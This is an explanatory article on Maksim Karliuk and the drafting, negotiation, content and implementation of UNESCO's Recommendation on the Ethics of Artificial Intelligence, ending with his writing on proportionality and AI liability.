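# Maksim Karliuk and the drafting of UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI

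## Who is Maksim Karliuk, and what was his part in the drafting?

Maksim Karliuk is a legal scholar who worked as a programme specialist for UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, and has also written on AI ethics under his own name. His documented connection to UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is as a member of the agency's staff. No source shows that he belonged to the group of 24 outside experts who wrote its first draft. The Recommendation sets out values, principles and policy measures, mainly for governments. UNESCO's member states adopted it on 23 November 2021, and the agency published the edition cited here the following year.

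### A text that states do not ratify

A treaty binds a state that has consented to it, usually by ratification, but states do not ratify a UNESCO recommendation. Under the agency's rules, the General Conference, its highest governing body, "formulates principles and norms for the international regulation of any particular question". It then invites member states to take whatever legislative or other steps they need to apply those norms at home, each in line with its own constitution. UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), a background paper for the drafters, explains that the agency also invites states to report on what they have done, generally every four years. UNESCO meant those reports to serve as its monitoring mechanism and to help it find good practice, gaps and new risks.

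Lawyers call this soft law, meaning international norms that states agree to but that do not legally bind them. *Member in the News*, a notice from the roboticists' professional society IEEE RAS, mistakenly called the planned text "an international law" when Edson Prestes of the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul in Brazil joined the drafting group.

The Recommendation's lack of legal force made it easier, in at least one instance, to keep its language strong. According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021), Russia and Iran wanted a paragraph on open data to refer to domestic legislation. A large majority of states refused. They reasoned that a non-binding text left each country's laws alone anyway, and they had already agreed not to weaken the wording.

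### From European law to UNESCO

Most of what is known of Karliuk's early career comes from an undated profile by Atlas Corps, a fellowship programme that places professionals from around the world with host organisations in the United States. When it was written, he had ten years of legal research experience and an LL.M., a master's degree in law, from the College of Europe in Bruges, where he had studied European law. He was finishing a doctorate in law at Ghent University. He was also a research fellow at the HSE–Skolkovo Institute for Law and Development, part of the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, where he worked on regional integration and the regulation of artificial intelligence. His American host was the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington.

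Karliuk came to AI through law, but he had an early interest in philosophy. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists a 2014 paper of his on psychological hedonism, the theory that people ultimately act only to gain pleasure or avoid pain. He proposed a reading based on a person's own values and principles, and argued that this version escapes the main counterexamples. The directory lists his specialisms as international law, the ethics of AI and the philosophy of law, and gives his location as London.

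He worked at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris after the Moscow fellowship. No source gives the date he joined, which is an important gap.

As the Recommendation neared adoption, he was named to the 2021 "35 under 35" list, according to a short author biography on the Cambridge Blog. The Barcelona Centre for International Affairs (CIDOB) compiles the list with Banco Santander to honour people aged 35 or younger whom the organisers regard as potential leaders in public life, business, the media, activism or scholarship. That year's forum was on algorithmic governance and AI, and CIDOB (2021) scheduled the announcement of the names for 11 November, twelve days before UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation. The centre's programme for the event contains no explanation of why it chose him, though the timing hints at a link to the Recommendation.

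### Drafters, staff and delegates

Three groups worked on the text. They are easy to confuse because UNESCO used "experts" for both the independent specialists who wrote the draft and the delegates whom governments sent to negotiate it.

The Ad Hoc Expert Group (AHEG) drafted the Recommendation. UNESCO's Director-General, Audrey Azoulay, appointed its 24 members in March 2020, seeking regional balance. Burger (2020), in *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI*, reported that the appointments ran for 24 months and that Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, was elected chair. She already sat on COMEST, UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science and technology, whose 2019 study had been the technical basis for the decision to prepare a recommendation. She told Burger that no global instrument yet existed mainly because AI disrupts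 so many sectors at once and countries differ so much in their readiness for it, and less because the field was new. She thought the most important task of the group's bureau, its steering committee, was to find ways to reflect every member's contribution in the text.

UNESCO asked the group to write a first draft that covered the whole topic and was good enough to translate and send straight to governments and others for comment. After a public consultation, the group had to revise that draft and report to the Director-General by mid-September 2020. The members could decide on content and structure, but they had to take account of existing UNESCO and United Nations sources. Governments, rather than the group, would agree the final wording.

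UNESCO's rapporteur called the group's members "independent experts", and formally they were, but at least one home institution saw its member partly as a national representative. When the Russian technical university Skoltech (2020) announced that its professor Maxim Fedorov had joined, it described him as representing "the Russian professional community". A committee attached to Russia's national commission for UNESCO was to speak for the country's specialists, and it held its founding meeting at the foreign ministry.

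The Secretariat, UNESCO's permanent staff, was formally responsible for helping the group prepare its reports, for preparing, translating and distributing the official documents, and for organising the meetings. In practice it also worked on the substance of the text. The background paper of April 2020 contained "research-based proposals on the potential substance and structure" of the text, including a provisional outline and tables of possible principles and policy actions. It proposed three foundational values: human rights, leaving no one behind, and protection of the environment. It justified including the environment on the grounds that existing AI guidelines mostly overlooked it, while the dominant AI methods used ever more data and therefore more energy. The paper also advised the experts not to attempt an authoritative definition of AI. On responsibility, it drew on the legal philosopher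 H. L. A. Hart to distinguish causing a result from bearing its consequences, since one does not imply the other.

The experts were free to reject all of this, but they kept at least some of it. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which went to governments that September, does not adopt a single definition of AI and puts strong emphasis on the environment. The experts may well have reached both positions without help, and agreement between a briefing and a draft is weak evidence of who persuaded whom. Still, whoever prepares the first paper has some influence over what follows. The staff had another chance to influence the text in January and February 2021, when they worked in written comments from 48 member states and two observers.

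Governments nominated technical and legal specialists to a special committee, which met online in two sessions between April and June 2021 with around 300 participants from 102 member states and 49 observers. The delegates made the decisions, while staff could explain and advise but had no vote. In June, Russia objected to the passages on ethical impact assessment (a structured review of an AI system's likely effects) and on assessing how ready countries were to apply the text, arguing among other things that evaluation was not UNESCO's business. The committee asked the Secretariat to respond. UNESCO's Assistant Director-General for Social and Human Sciences replied that such practical tools fell within the agency's mandate and that it had built them for earlier instruments.

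### Where Karliuk fits

The most direct evidence is a conference notice that Sockheng Thai wrote for FARI, an AI institute in Brussels. Thai introduced Karliuk as a programme specialist in social and human science at UNESCO in Paris, who would speak about the Recommendation and the vision of "AI for the Common Good" behind it. The notice is undated, but Thai wrote that UNESCO had published its report on the Recommendation "this year", which fits 2022. The notice therefore places Karliuk on the staff after the vote, presenting a finished text. Thai did not say whether he already worked there in 2020, when the experts were writing it.

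On the cover page of the September 2020 draft, UNESCO credited its Bioethics and Ethics of Science Section and the Assistant Director-General for social and human sciences with supporting the expert group, but named no individual staff. Karliuk's job title puts him in the social and human sciences sector, though not necessarily in that section. If he had joined by then, he was most likely among the staff who prepared papers for the experts and handled comments on their text. This is an inference from an organisation chart, and nobody has supplied his starting date.

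His own writing suggests the same but does not settle the question. In *Proportionality principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2023), a commentary in the journal *AI and Ethics*, Karliuk stated that the opinions were his own and not necessarily UNESCO's. Employees of international organisations routinely add such a line, but an outside adviser might too. He also said in a note that he was not interpreting the Recommendation's own principle of proportionality, a sensible precaution for someone whose reading could be mistaken for the official one. In the acknowledgements, he thanked Hamid Ekbia, a professor, for comments and Louise Moutel for research assistance, but did not mention the drafting.

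The background paper of April 2020 contains a sentence about "conceptual and procedural divergences in the sets of principles", which leave it unclear which principles should come first and how to resolve conflicts between them. Almost the same sentence appears in the abstract of Karliuk's article. The environmental harm done by current AI methods also comes up in both texts. These similarities suggest that he may have written the paper, or that part of it.

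Karliuk may have written the paragraph, but UNESCO named no author, and the overlap has other possible explanations. He could have reused the language of a document he knew from work. Both texts could also have drawn on a third. His reference list includes a widely cited 2019 survey of AI ethics guidelines by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, an obvious source for an account of how such principles diverge. Even proof that he wrote the paragraph would show only that he helped write a briefing for the experts, not that he wrote a clause that states adopted.

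Membership of the expert group, the AHEG, was usually made public. Skoltech announced Fedorov's, the roboticists' society announced Prestes's, and Ruttkamp-Bloem's biography for the World Science Forum opens with her chairing of the group. None of the profiles or notices describing Karliuk lists him as a member. His Cambridge Blog biography mentions work "with international organizations" and the Barcelona list, and a seat among 24 specialists chosen by the head of UNESCO would be an odd thing to leave out. The biography is only two sentences long, so the omission doesn't prove he wasn't a member, but anyone who calls him one or credits him with a particular provision needs a source. Karliuk has made no public statement describing what he did during the drafting.

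Karliuk could be confused with Maxim Fedorov, the Russian member of the group, partly because their first names are different transliterations of the same name. Their institutions also had similar names. Fedorov, who directed a centre for computational science and engineering, worked at Skoltech, the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology, while Karliuk, a lawyer, had been at the HSE–Skolkovo Institute. Thai listed Karliuk as a member of a different official expert group, a European Commission group on AI and data in education and training. The label "AHEG" is also ambiguous, because UNESCO went on using it after 2021 for a group that works on putting the Recommendation into practice, to which Ruttkamp-Bloem also belongs.

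## How did the draft become a text that 193 states adopted?

UNESCO's member states gave the agency two years to produce the Recommendation. The pandemic began a few months in, so the experts and later the government delegates did nearly all the work online. The figure of 193 is UNESCO's whole membership, on whose behalf the General Conference adopts texts, but far fewer states took part.

### From a study to a mandate

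The advisory commission COMEST laid the groundwork. It had reported on robots in 2017 and finished its *Preliminary Study on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in February 2019. Speaking for COMEST at a panel of the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek gave a reason for an agency for education and culture to take on AI. According to ITU's *Session 195 transcript*, he called AI "a technology of the mind", meaning that it affects how people think, understand the world and make choices. He saw the life of the mind as UNESCO's business. Verbeek later became a vice-chair of the expert group, and his argument appears in the first line of the Recommendation's preamble, which includes "the human mind" in its account of how AI affects human lives.

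UNESCO's Executive Board, which oversees the agency between conferences, welcomed the study, according to *Estudio preliminar sobre un posible instrumento normativo relativo a la etica* (2019), the Spanish version of a UNESCO paper for that year's General Conference. In November 2019 the conference declared a recommendation "timely and relevant" and asked for a draft by its next session, in 2021.

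### The experts' drafts

The expert group began work at the end of March 2020. The staff's background paper for the group, UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), is dated 10 April, ten days before the group's online plenary. Much of the paper consists of two long tables. In the first, staff listed the principles from the COMEST study as a baseline and added similar principles from other bodies, including the OECD, the Council of Europe and a trade union federation. The second lists policy actions that governments or companies might take. Staff also supplied an outline of the Recommendation, with headings for the three values they had proposed and blank spaces for ten principles and five policy actions.

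The staff thought principles would be easy to find because many AI guidelines already existed. Those guidelines were too vague to apply, so the staff expected the experts' hardest job to be clarifying the principles and making them work in practice.

Some of the staff's suggestions lasted. They proposed that a public body should first ask whether AI is appropriate in a given area, and only then which method to use. UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the version that government delegates approved in June 2021, recommends that states assess their own AI systems in that order. Other suggestions were dropped or weakened. The staff wanted a short text, but the draft ran to about 140 numbered paragraphs. They also suggested ethics officers with the power to veto projects. The delegates' version only encourages organisations to "consider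 adding" an ethics officer or some other mechanism, and doesn't mention a veto.

The experts finished UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics*, dated 15 May 2020, in about six weeks. They kept all three of the staff's values, under almost identical headings, and added human dignity, living in harmony and trustworthiness. The similar headings are better evidence of staff influence than the view on defining AI that the experts and staff shared.

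From June to August, UNESCO put this version out for consultation. UNESCO counted more than 800 responses online, more than 500 participants in regional and subregional meetings, and about 500 more in deliberation workshops that partner organisations ran. Together, these people made more than 50,000 comments on the text.

The experts had about three weeks to work through more than 2,000 comments per member. According to UNESCO's *Ethics of artificial intelligence*, an overview of the process, they started on the feedback in mid-August, met from 31 August to 4 September, and finished the new draft on 7 September. Somebody, most likely the Secretariat, must have sorted and condensed the comments first.

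The September draft differed a good deal from the May version, though it is hard to trace any one change to a particular comment. The experts cut the six values to four, merging dignity with human rights and dropping trustworthiness because they now saw it as the result of putting the principles into practice. They also rewrote a passage about the distant future. In May they had warned that AI could one day challenge humans' special sense of "experience and consciousness", adding that this was not yet the case. In September they changed the phrase to "experience and agency" and removed the reassurance.

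### Governments take over

Governments had until 31 December 2020 to comment in writing, but only 48, a quarter of the membership, did so. UNESCO sent the amended text to all member states in March 2021 with its *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation on the Ethics* (2021).

The main account of the negotiations is UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), by Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia. Delegates from 102 member states took part, as did observers from the United States and the Holy See, neither of which was then a member.

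The first session, from 26 to 30 April, covered only a very small part of the text, even though the chair, Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, had persuaded delegates to limit themselves to substantive amendments that mattered greatly to their countries. So he held informal talks before the second session. Over twelve days between 1 and 18 June, 130 experts from 70 countries spent more than 40 hours on over 300 amendments. The talks had no decision-making power, but many of the same people returned for the second session, from 21 to 25 June, where delegates approved most of the paragraphs as they stood after the talks.

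Among the objectors, Geingos named Russia and Iran most often. She usually named a state because it had asked her to note its position, so her report is a better guide to who was left dissatisfied than to who argued most. Iran wanted the text to condemn "unilateral coercive measures", a diplomatic term for sanctions that states impose without UN authority, because they hinder sanctioned countries' cooperation on AI. Most delegates thought the subject lay outside UNESCO's mandate. As a compromise, they added "including through multilateralism" to a preamble passage on global cooperation.

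Both countries also wanted to remove the precedence of human rights from a paragraph on cultural diversity, and Russia wanted to remove local customs and religious traditions too. The other delegates regarded the paragraph as a delicate compromise and left it unchanged. Russia got the words "on a voluntary basis" into the opening clause, although several states thought them unnecessary in a non-binding text. Iran obtained a reference to the UN Charter in the preamble.

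Other governments had narrower complaints. Japan did not want to rule out legal personality for AI systems permanently, since there was no international consensus on the question. Singapore worried about a provision that transparency might require sharing code or datasets where human rights were under serious threat. It argued that the provision could harm privacy, intellectual property and cybersecurity, since there was no indication of who would receive the code or data. The United Kingdom asked where a paragraph on human interconnectedness had come from. The source was Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which a person is a person through other people.

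### What changed between September 2020 and June 2021

Comparing the experts' September draft with the June text shows how much governments' input changed it. The comparison cannot distinguish the delegates' changes from those the Secretariat had already made in response to written comments.

In September the scope clause began by stating that the Recommendation "addresses ethical issues related to AI". By June the Recommendation covered those issues only "to the extent that they are within UNESCO's mandate". Governments nevertheless kept the boldest words in the clause, which offer societies "a basis to accept or reject AI technologies". The experts had added that phrase after the May version.

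Geingos did not explain the new limit. She went through the opening paragraphs that delegates had left unresolved in April, and the one containing the limit was not among them, so they had probably settled it by then or received it in that form. The most likely reason for the limit is the one delegates gave for refusing to mention sanctions, that UNESCO should keep to its remit. The limit had little visible effect on the rest of the text, which still has policy chapters on the economy, labour and health.

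Geingos gave a reason for the main change to the definition of AI. The experts had described AI systems as "technological systems" that process information in a way resembling intelligent behaviour. In April, delegates disagreed over whether to call them "socio-technological", a word that also covers the people and institutions around a machine. In June they dropped the adjective and kept "systems", to cover the broadest range. Geingos did not explain a second change to the same passage, which looks like a technical correction. The experts had listed robots and internet-connected devices as AI methods, alongside machine learning, whereas the June text describes them as things in which AI can be used.

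In September, the experts listed "weaponization" among the ethical issues. By June it was gone, and the list included "dual use" (technology with both civilian and military applications) and "security and policing". Geingos's report contains no reason for this change either. A concern about UNESCO's mandate would explain it, and so would governments' reluctance to discuss weapons in a text on ethics. The governments did add the peaceful use of AI to the Recommendation's aims, which partly makes up for the removal.

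Delegates had more trouble with the list of prohibited grounds for discrimination. In September it included sexual orientation and gender identity. The June list omits both, adds race, colour and descent, and ends with "any other grounds". A working group drew up the new list in April, but the plenary did not approve it until delegates returned to it in June. Nobody recorded why the two grounds were removed. Russia objected to the term "gender diversity" elsewhere in the text because not every country recognises the concept. Similar objections may have led to the removal, but that is a guess. The phrase "any other grounds" allows governments to include sexual orientation and gender identity but does not require them to.

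The September draft gave people "the right to be aware" when a decision rested on an algorithm. Some states wanted to keep to the rights listed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and delegates agreed to remove the word "right" from this passage, while keeping it for privacy. The June text said instead that people "should be fully informed". It added that they should be able to learn the reasons for a decision affecting their rights and put their case to a designated member of staff who can correct it. Because the text is non-binding, these practical steps probably matter more than the word "right" would have.

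### Did the final text answer its critics?

Global Partners Digital (GPD), an organisation that works on human rights in digital policy, published its criticism of the March text on 30 April 2021, the last day of the first session. In *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), it objected mainly to the emphasis on ethics. GPD argued that human rights law already dealt with most of the harms in question, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and that a separate ethical framework would imply this law was inadequate. Governments that wanted to escape their obligations could then use the framework to justify weaker standards.

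Some delegates had the same worry, and the final text largely addressed it. The chair of the expert group assured them that nobody intended to replace law, but they insisted that human rights law be clearly ranked as the most important source, with ethics as guidance. In the September preamble, ethical values were to provide guidance where legal norms were unclear or did not yet exist. The June text omits this wording and refers more often to states' human rights obligations. GPD acknowledged the improvement in its assessment of the finished text, also called *UNESCO’s Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), and welcomed a new sentence against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance.

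GPD had also complained that the March text required a final human decision only in matters of life and death. It wanted the same safeguard wherever AI seriously affected someone's human rights, such as in criminal sentencing. In June delegates extended the requirement to decisions whose effects are "irreversible or difficult to reverse", which arguably covers a prison sentence. GPD still found the language too weak, but it quoted a different sentence, under which life and death decisions should not, as a rule, be left to AI. GPD seems to have given the delegates too little credit. The June change came after GPD's criticism, but nothing in Geingos's report connects the two.

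The final text mostly did not address GPD's other complaints. GPD had asked UNESCO to remove undefined terms such as "quality of life" and "just" societies, but both remain. It had also warned that around 100 detailed policy recommendations, with no order of priority, would obscure the important ones. The final text still has eleven policy areas, and GPD did not raise the point again.

### Adoption

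The General Conference had little left to do. The preamble, scope clause and definition that UNESCO published after the vote match the June text apart from copy-editing. One edit put "Ethical Impact Assessment" in lower case in the scope clause, where Russia had objected to the capital letters. Director-General Azoulay told journalists that many had thought it "extremely hard if not impossible" for 193 states to find common ground, according to Global Issues' *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021).

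Member states adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021, the date given in its operative clause. Nepal News' *UNESCO member states adopt first global agreement on AI ethics* (2021) also reported that states adopted the text on Tuesday the 23rd and that Azoulay presented it on Thursday the 25th. UNESCO's overview of the process gives 24 November, probably because the conference closed that day. UNESCO (2021) said in its news announcement that the session ended "with the adoption of key agreements", which makes the two dates easy to confuse. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) gives 25 November, the day of Azoulay's presentation, and mistakenly calls the adopted text "a first draft".

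## What does the adopted Recommendation ask states to do, and have they done it?

Most of the adopted text makes recommendations to governments. In the five years since the vote, countries have most often responded by studying, with UNESCO's help, how prepared they are to follow the recommendations. There is much less evidence that governments have changed laws or dropped AI systems because of the Recommendation.

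### From ideals to measures

UNESCO's text begins with four values, which it calls "motivating ideals": human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Ten principles express those values more concretely: proportionality and doing no harm; safety and security; fairness and non-discrimination; sustainability; privacy and data protection; human oversight; transparency and explainability; responsibility and accountability; awareness and literacy; and governance that involves many parties and adapts over time. The text then sets out measures for applying the principles in eleven policy areas, and a short chapter covers monitoring.

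In 2020, UNESCO's staff raised the problem of conflicts between principles, which the adopted text only partly solves. Under it, governments should weigh competing principles case by case, and any limit on human rights must have a lawful basis and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. The text has no other rule for deciding whether, for example, transparency should come before privacy.

For a person subject to an automated decision, the principles on oversight, transparency and responsibility probably matter most. Human oversight is largely about responsibility for the outcome. People may hand a decision to an AI system for efficiency, but they remain responsible for it. Governments should ensure that responsibility can always be traced to a person or an existing legal entity. Oversight also includes supervision by the public and by the individual operating the system.

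In the Recommendation, transparency means giving people appropriate information about an AI system and its use, while explainability means making its results intelligible. Results and the steps leading to them "should aim to be understandable and traceable", as far as the context requires. People should get a meaningful explanation of any decision whose effects are not temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low-risk. UNESCO (2023) set a higher standard in a booklet of key facts about the Recommendation, stating that experts must be able to interpret the logic of a decision fully, which researchers cannot yet do for large language models.

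Under the Recommendation, liability should fall on "AI actors" according to their role. The term covers anyone involved at any stage, from researchers and financiers to end users, which makes it hard for a company to claim that the rules don't apply to it. The Recommendation leaves how to divide blame among the participants to national liability law.

### The eleven policy areas

| Policy area | One of the measures for governments |
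|---|---|
| Ethical impact assessment | Adopt a procedure for assessing AI systems, especially those of public authorities |
| Ethical governance and stewardship | Investigate harm from AI systems and provide redress |
| Data policy | Protect people's right to see and erase their personal data in AI systems |
| Development and international cooperation | Promote research leadership by people from poorer countries |
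| Environment and ecosystems | Assess the energy use and carbon footprint of AI |
| Gender | Dedicate public funds to schemes that respond to the needs of women and girls |
| Culture | Assess how AI affects the owners of works used to train it |
| Education and research | Develop AI ethics courses for all levels of education |
| Communication and information | Ensure that users learn why a platform removed their content and can appeal |
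| Economy and labour | Retrain workers whose jobs are at risk and explore safety nets for those who cannot retrain |
| Health and social well-being | Keep final decisions on diagnosis and treatment with humans |

The Recommendation mostly uses "should". It uses "must" mainly where international law already binds states, as in the gender chapter, where governments "must ensure" that AI does not violate the human rights of girls and women. Some wording is weaker. Governments "are encouraged to" develop national AI strategies and "may wish to consider" setting up an ethics commission or observatory to monitor results.

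The chapter on ethical impact assessment is fairly firm. Governments "should adopt a regulatory framework" with a procedure for predicting the consequences of AI systems and reducing risks, and the assessments should include external review. But states have two loopholes. An earlier paragraph recommends impact assessments "such as" the ethical kind, so a state could choose another kind, and assessments need to be open to the public only "where appropriate".

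The data chapter uses stronger language about individuals' rights than about companies' data. Governments "should ensure that individuals retain rights over their personal data", and should fully secure sensitive records such as genetic data and criminal convictions. To open up data for public benefit, they need only "consider reviewing" their policies and "encourage" companies to share what they collect. Investing in high-quality public datasets is a suggestion for when it is "possible and feasible".

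The environment chapter contains some of the strongest language. Governments should ensure that developers and users favour methods that need less data and energy. If the environmental damage would be disproportionate, "AI should not be used". If nobody can show that an application will work as intended, or that safeguards justify its use, the precautionary principle "must be favoured". But the chapter sets no threshold for disproportionate damage, so a government that wants a large data centre can decide that the benefits justify the damage.

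### An example: ranking benefit claimants

Suppose a welfare ministry wants software that ranks benefit claimants by how likely their claims are to contain errors, so that inspectors can check the highest-ranked cases first. The relevant instructions are in several chapters of the Recommendation, but together they form a sequence for the ministry to follow.

The ministry should first ask whether it needs AI. Random checks or a few simple rules might work just as well. If AI is appropriate, the ministry should choose a method and check whether the system would breach the state's human rights obligations. If it would, the ministry should prohibit its use.

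The 2023 booklet suggests that the project team next work with the affected communities to ask who is most likely to be harmed, how, and whether there are resources to prevent it. In this case, past inspectors may have checked disabled claimants or people with irregular incomes more often. Software trained on their records could then rank the same groups highly, and their payments might be delayed while inspectors investigate. The assessment should also cover privacy and differences between men and women.

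If the team identifies a potential risk to human rights, it should test the software broadly before release, under real conditions if necessary. Outside reviewers should examine it too. Welfare is among the sensitive uses the Recommendation names, so bodies such as the data protection authority should monitor the software's social and economic effects once it is running. A claimant should be told that an algorithm played a part in a decision, and should be able to get the reasons and ask a member of staff to correct the decision.

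The procedure would force the ministry to look for problems it might otherwise miss. It would not set a limit on how many claimants can be wrongly flagged, or specify who should choose the outside reviewers. A careless ministry could complete every step and still put a bad system into use.

### What governments have done so far

UNESCO launched two tools in Prague on 13 December 2022 that it had promised in the Recommendation, one for readiness assessment and one for ethical impact assessment. The readiness assessment examines a country's laws, society, economy, education and technical infrastructure, and ends with policy advice. Chile was the first country to finish one, according to Indice Latam. A Chilean consultancy under contract to UNESCO did the work with the government in less than a year.

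The best recent figures come from a paper UNESCO (2025) submitted to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development for its panel of 17 November 2025. Readiness assessments were under way in more than 70 countries, over a third of UNESCO's membership. This figure includes unfinished assessments, and UNESCO gave no separate total for completed ones. Much of the money came from outside UNESCO, and the projects it listed with funding from Japan, the European Commission and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation cover up to 57 countries.

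Many of the problems that UNESCO reported had to do with basic capacity:

- In South Africa, only 15% of people had basic computer skills, against a global average of roughly 44%.
- In Kenya, 17% of the rural population had internet access, compared with 44% in urban areas, and most of the country's nine data centres were in Nairobi.
- Indonesia spent 0.2% of its GDP on research and development.
- In Senegal, farming tools and environmental models trained only on data from urban, French-speaking areas worked poorly in the countryside and in local languages.
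- In Chile, ministries struggled to coordinate on data, and the country had no policies on AI and the environment.

UNESCO probably chose so many findings on skills and infrastructure because the commission had asked about science and innovation. Still, those findings suggest that some governments would struggle to carry out the procedure in the benefits example even if they wanted to. A country with few trained specialists will have trouble finding outside reviewers for its welfare software.

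UNESCO also reported that after its assessment, Chile passed a cybersecurity law, created an agency to enforce it, and relaunched its national open data portal. UNESCO had meant the assessment to inform an update of Chile's AI policy, so some influence is plausible. But governments have many reasons to pass cybersecurity laws, and UNESCO offered no evidence that Chile would have acted differently without the assessment.

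Ethical impact assessment is the first of the policy areas, but it has made less visible progress. In the November 2025 paper, it appears mainly as part of the European Commission's project, which was piloting it alongside the readiness method in 18 countries. UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation also studied 2,972 companies and found that impact assessment and worker protections remained uneven while AI use accelerated, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*.

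More countries took up the readiness assessment in 2026. India published its report in February after consulting more than 600 people from government, universities, industry and civil society, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India's progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026). UNESCO (2026) announced the launch of a report on Laos. Kazakhstan began its assessment in May, according to AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO's AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026).

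In September, Saudi Arabia hosted UNESCO's fourth global forum on AI ethics, where about 60 ministers and international representatives adopted a joint declaration. It urged continued reliance on the Recommendation and more UNESCO support for national strategies. The passages quoted in allAfrica's *Une déclaration internationale appelle à un déploiement 'éthique, sûr et durable'* (2026) contain no deadlines or targets.

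UNESCO's leaders gave different impressions of progress that month. Khaled El Enany, who succeeded Azoulay as Director-General, said countries were increasingly turning ethical principles into policies and institutions, according to Qatar News Agency's *UNESCO Chief Says AI Governance Requires Combined Global Efforts* (2026). His deputy, Asa Regner, told the forum that "governance struggles to keep pace" with AI, as quoted in Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026). Both may be right, since countries can adopt more policies and still fall behind the technology.

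### The United States is about to leave

The United States was not a member of UNESCO when states negotiated and voted on the Recommendation. It rejoined in 2023, but in July 2025 the Trump administration gave notice that the country would leave again on 31 December 2026. The State Department said the country remains a full member until then, according to Axios' *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (2025).

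The US departure from UNESCO changes little in law, because the Recommendation never bound any member. But the text will no longer be addressed to the government of the country where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based. American companies will still have to follow any national laws that other countries base on it. Membership doesn't guarantee interest either, since neither the United States nor China sent a government delegation to UNESCO's AI ethics forum in June 2025, according to The Star's *UN agency pushes AI ethics standards as US-China tech rivalry deepens* (2025).

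Money may be the more immediate problem. Digital Watch's *UNESCO Executive Board* (2025) reports that members worried about the budget and the effect of withdrawals at the board's October 2025 meeting. Outside funding gives the readiness assessments some protection, but it makes the programme depend on donors' continued interest.

### Objections to the text

The most common complaint is that the Recommendation is not binding. The Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory* (2026), a catalogue of AI policy documents, describes the UN's and UNESCO's texts as "politically binding at most" and contrasts them with the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention. A United Nations advisory body said of AI norms in general that compliance "often rests on voluntarism".

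Defenders reply that soft law can shape national law. Chile is a possible example, as is the African Union, whose continental AI strategy UNESCO has supported with guidance drawn from 28 African readiness assessments. These examples show that UNESCO's advice reaches policymakers, which is a real achievement for a non-binding text, but they don't show how much of that advice becomes law.

Defenders also point to the reports that UNESCO requests from states, which Azoulay mentioned at the adoption in a statement reproduced in Beijing Normal University's *教科文组织会员国通过首份人工智能伦理全球协议*. Regular reports could embarrass governments that do nothing, but the Recommendation sets no penalty for failing to report. UNESCO's evidence to the UN commission came from readiness assessments and its own projects rather than from national reports.

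Another objection is that the Recommendation is so broad that its important recommendations can get lost, as Global Partners Digital had warned. A readiness assessment can help by identifying what a particular country most needs to do. The text also allows for each state's "circumstances and priorities", though a government could use that freedom to pick the easy measures and ignore the rest.

One clear benefit of the Recommendation's breadth is that it covers subjects a shorter text might well have left out. A year before the release of ChatGPT, governments agreed that people should be able to tell whether they are dealing with an AI system, and that states should study AI's effects on mental health and pay attention to companion robots and chatbots.

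Critics can also find passages that are vague or seem opportunistic. One calls for an "organic, immediate, uncalculated bond of solidarity", which no official could turn into a rule. Another recommends that museums and libraries use AI to highlight their collections, which has more to do with promoting the technology than with its ethics. In the final chapters, UNESCO claims "the vocation to be the principal United Nations agency" for promoting the Recommendation. Culture is part of UNESCO's mandate, so a chapter on museums is defensible, and some vagueness was probably necessary for so many governments to agree. In its booklet, UNESCO also defends the broad description of AI, arguing that a narrow definition would soon be out of date. That is a good reason to keep the definition open, but it doesn't justify the vagueness of the passage on solidarity.

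## What aims does Karliuk give for AI ethics, and does his case for proportionality hold?

In his own writing, Karliuk treats AI ethics mainly as a way to decide whether using AI for a particular purpose is justified. His preferred tool is proportionality, a legal principle that a measure must serve a legitimate aim and go no further than that aim requires. The principle works well for ruling out AI that is useless or unnecessary. It helps less when a system is useful but also does harm, because someone still has to decide how much harm the benefit justifies.

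### Who answers for an autonomous machine?

Karliuk was a research fellow in Moscow when he wrote an article on the ethics and law of AI for the Russian International Affairs Council, a foreign-policy think tank. The council included the article in a collection by Scheftelowitsch, Karliuk and colleagues (2018), *International and Social Impacts of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*.

Karliuk argued that AI systems were becoming more autonomous. They were taking on harder tasks and could affect the world more, while people were becoming less able to understand, predict and control them. He thought most people underestimated how far this had gone. Modern law relies on predictability, so a system that learns from experience and does things its makers never intended poses a legal as well as an ethical problem.

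Karliuk saw ethics and law as inseparable, because many legal decisions depend on the answer to an ethical question. One of his examples was a self-driving car that cannot avoid an accident. Representatives of Mercedes had said that its cars would put passengers first. Germany's transport ministry replied that choosing between lives by set criteria would be illegal, and that the manufacturer would be liable for any injury or death. Karliuk then asked what would stop China's government from making manufacturers sacrifice whoever had the lowest rating in its social credit system, which rates citizens on how law-abiding and useful they are. Face recognition and access to the ratings would make this technically possible, but he did not claim that China was planning such a law.

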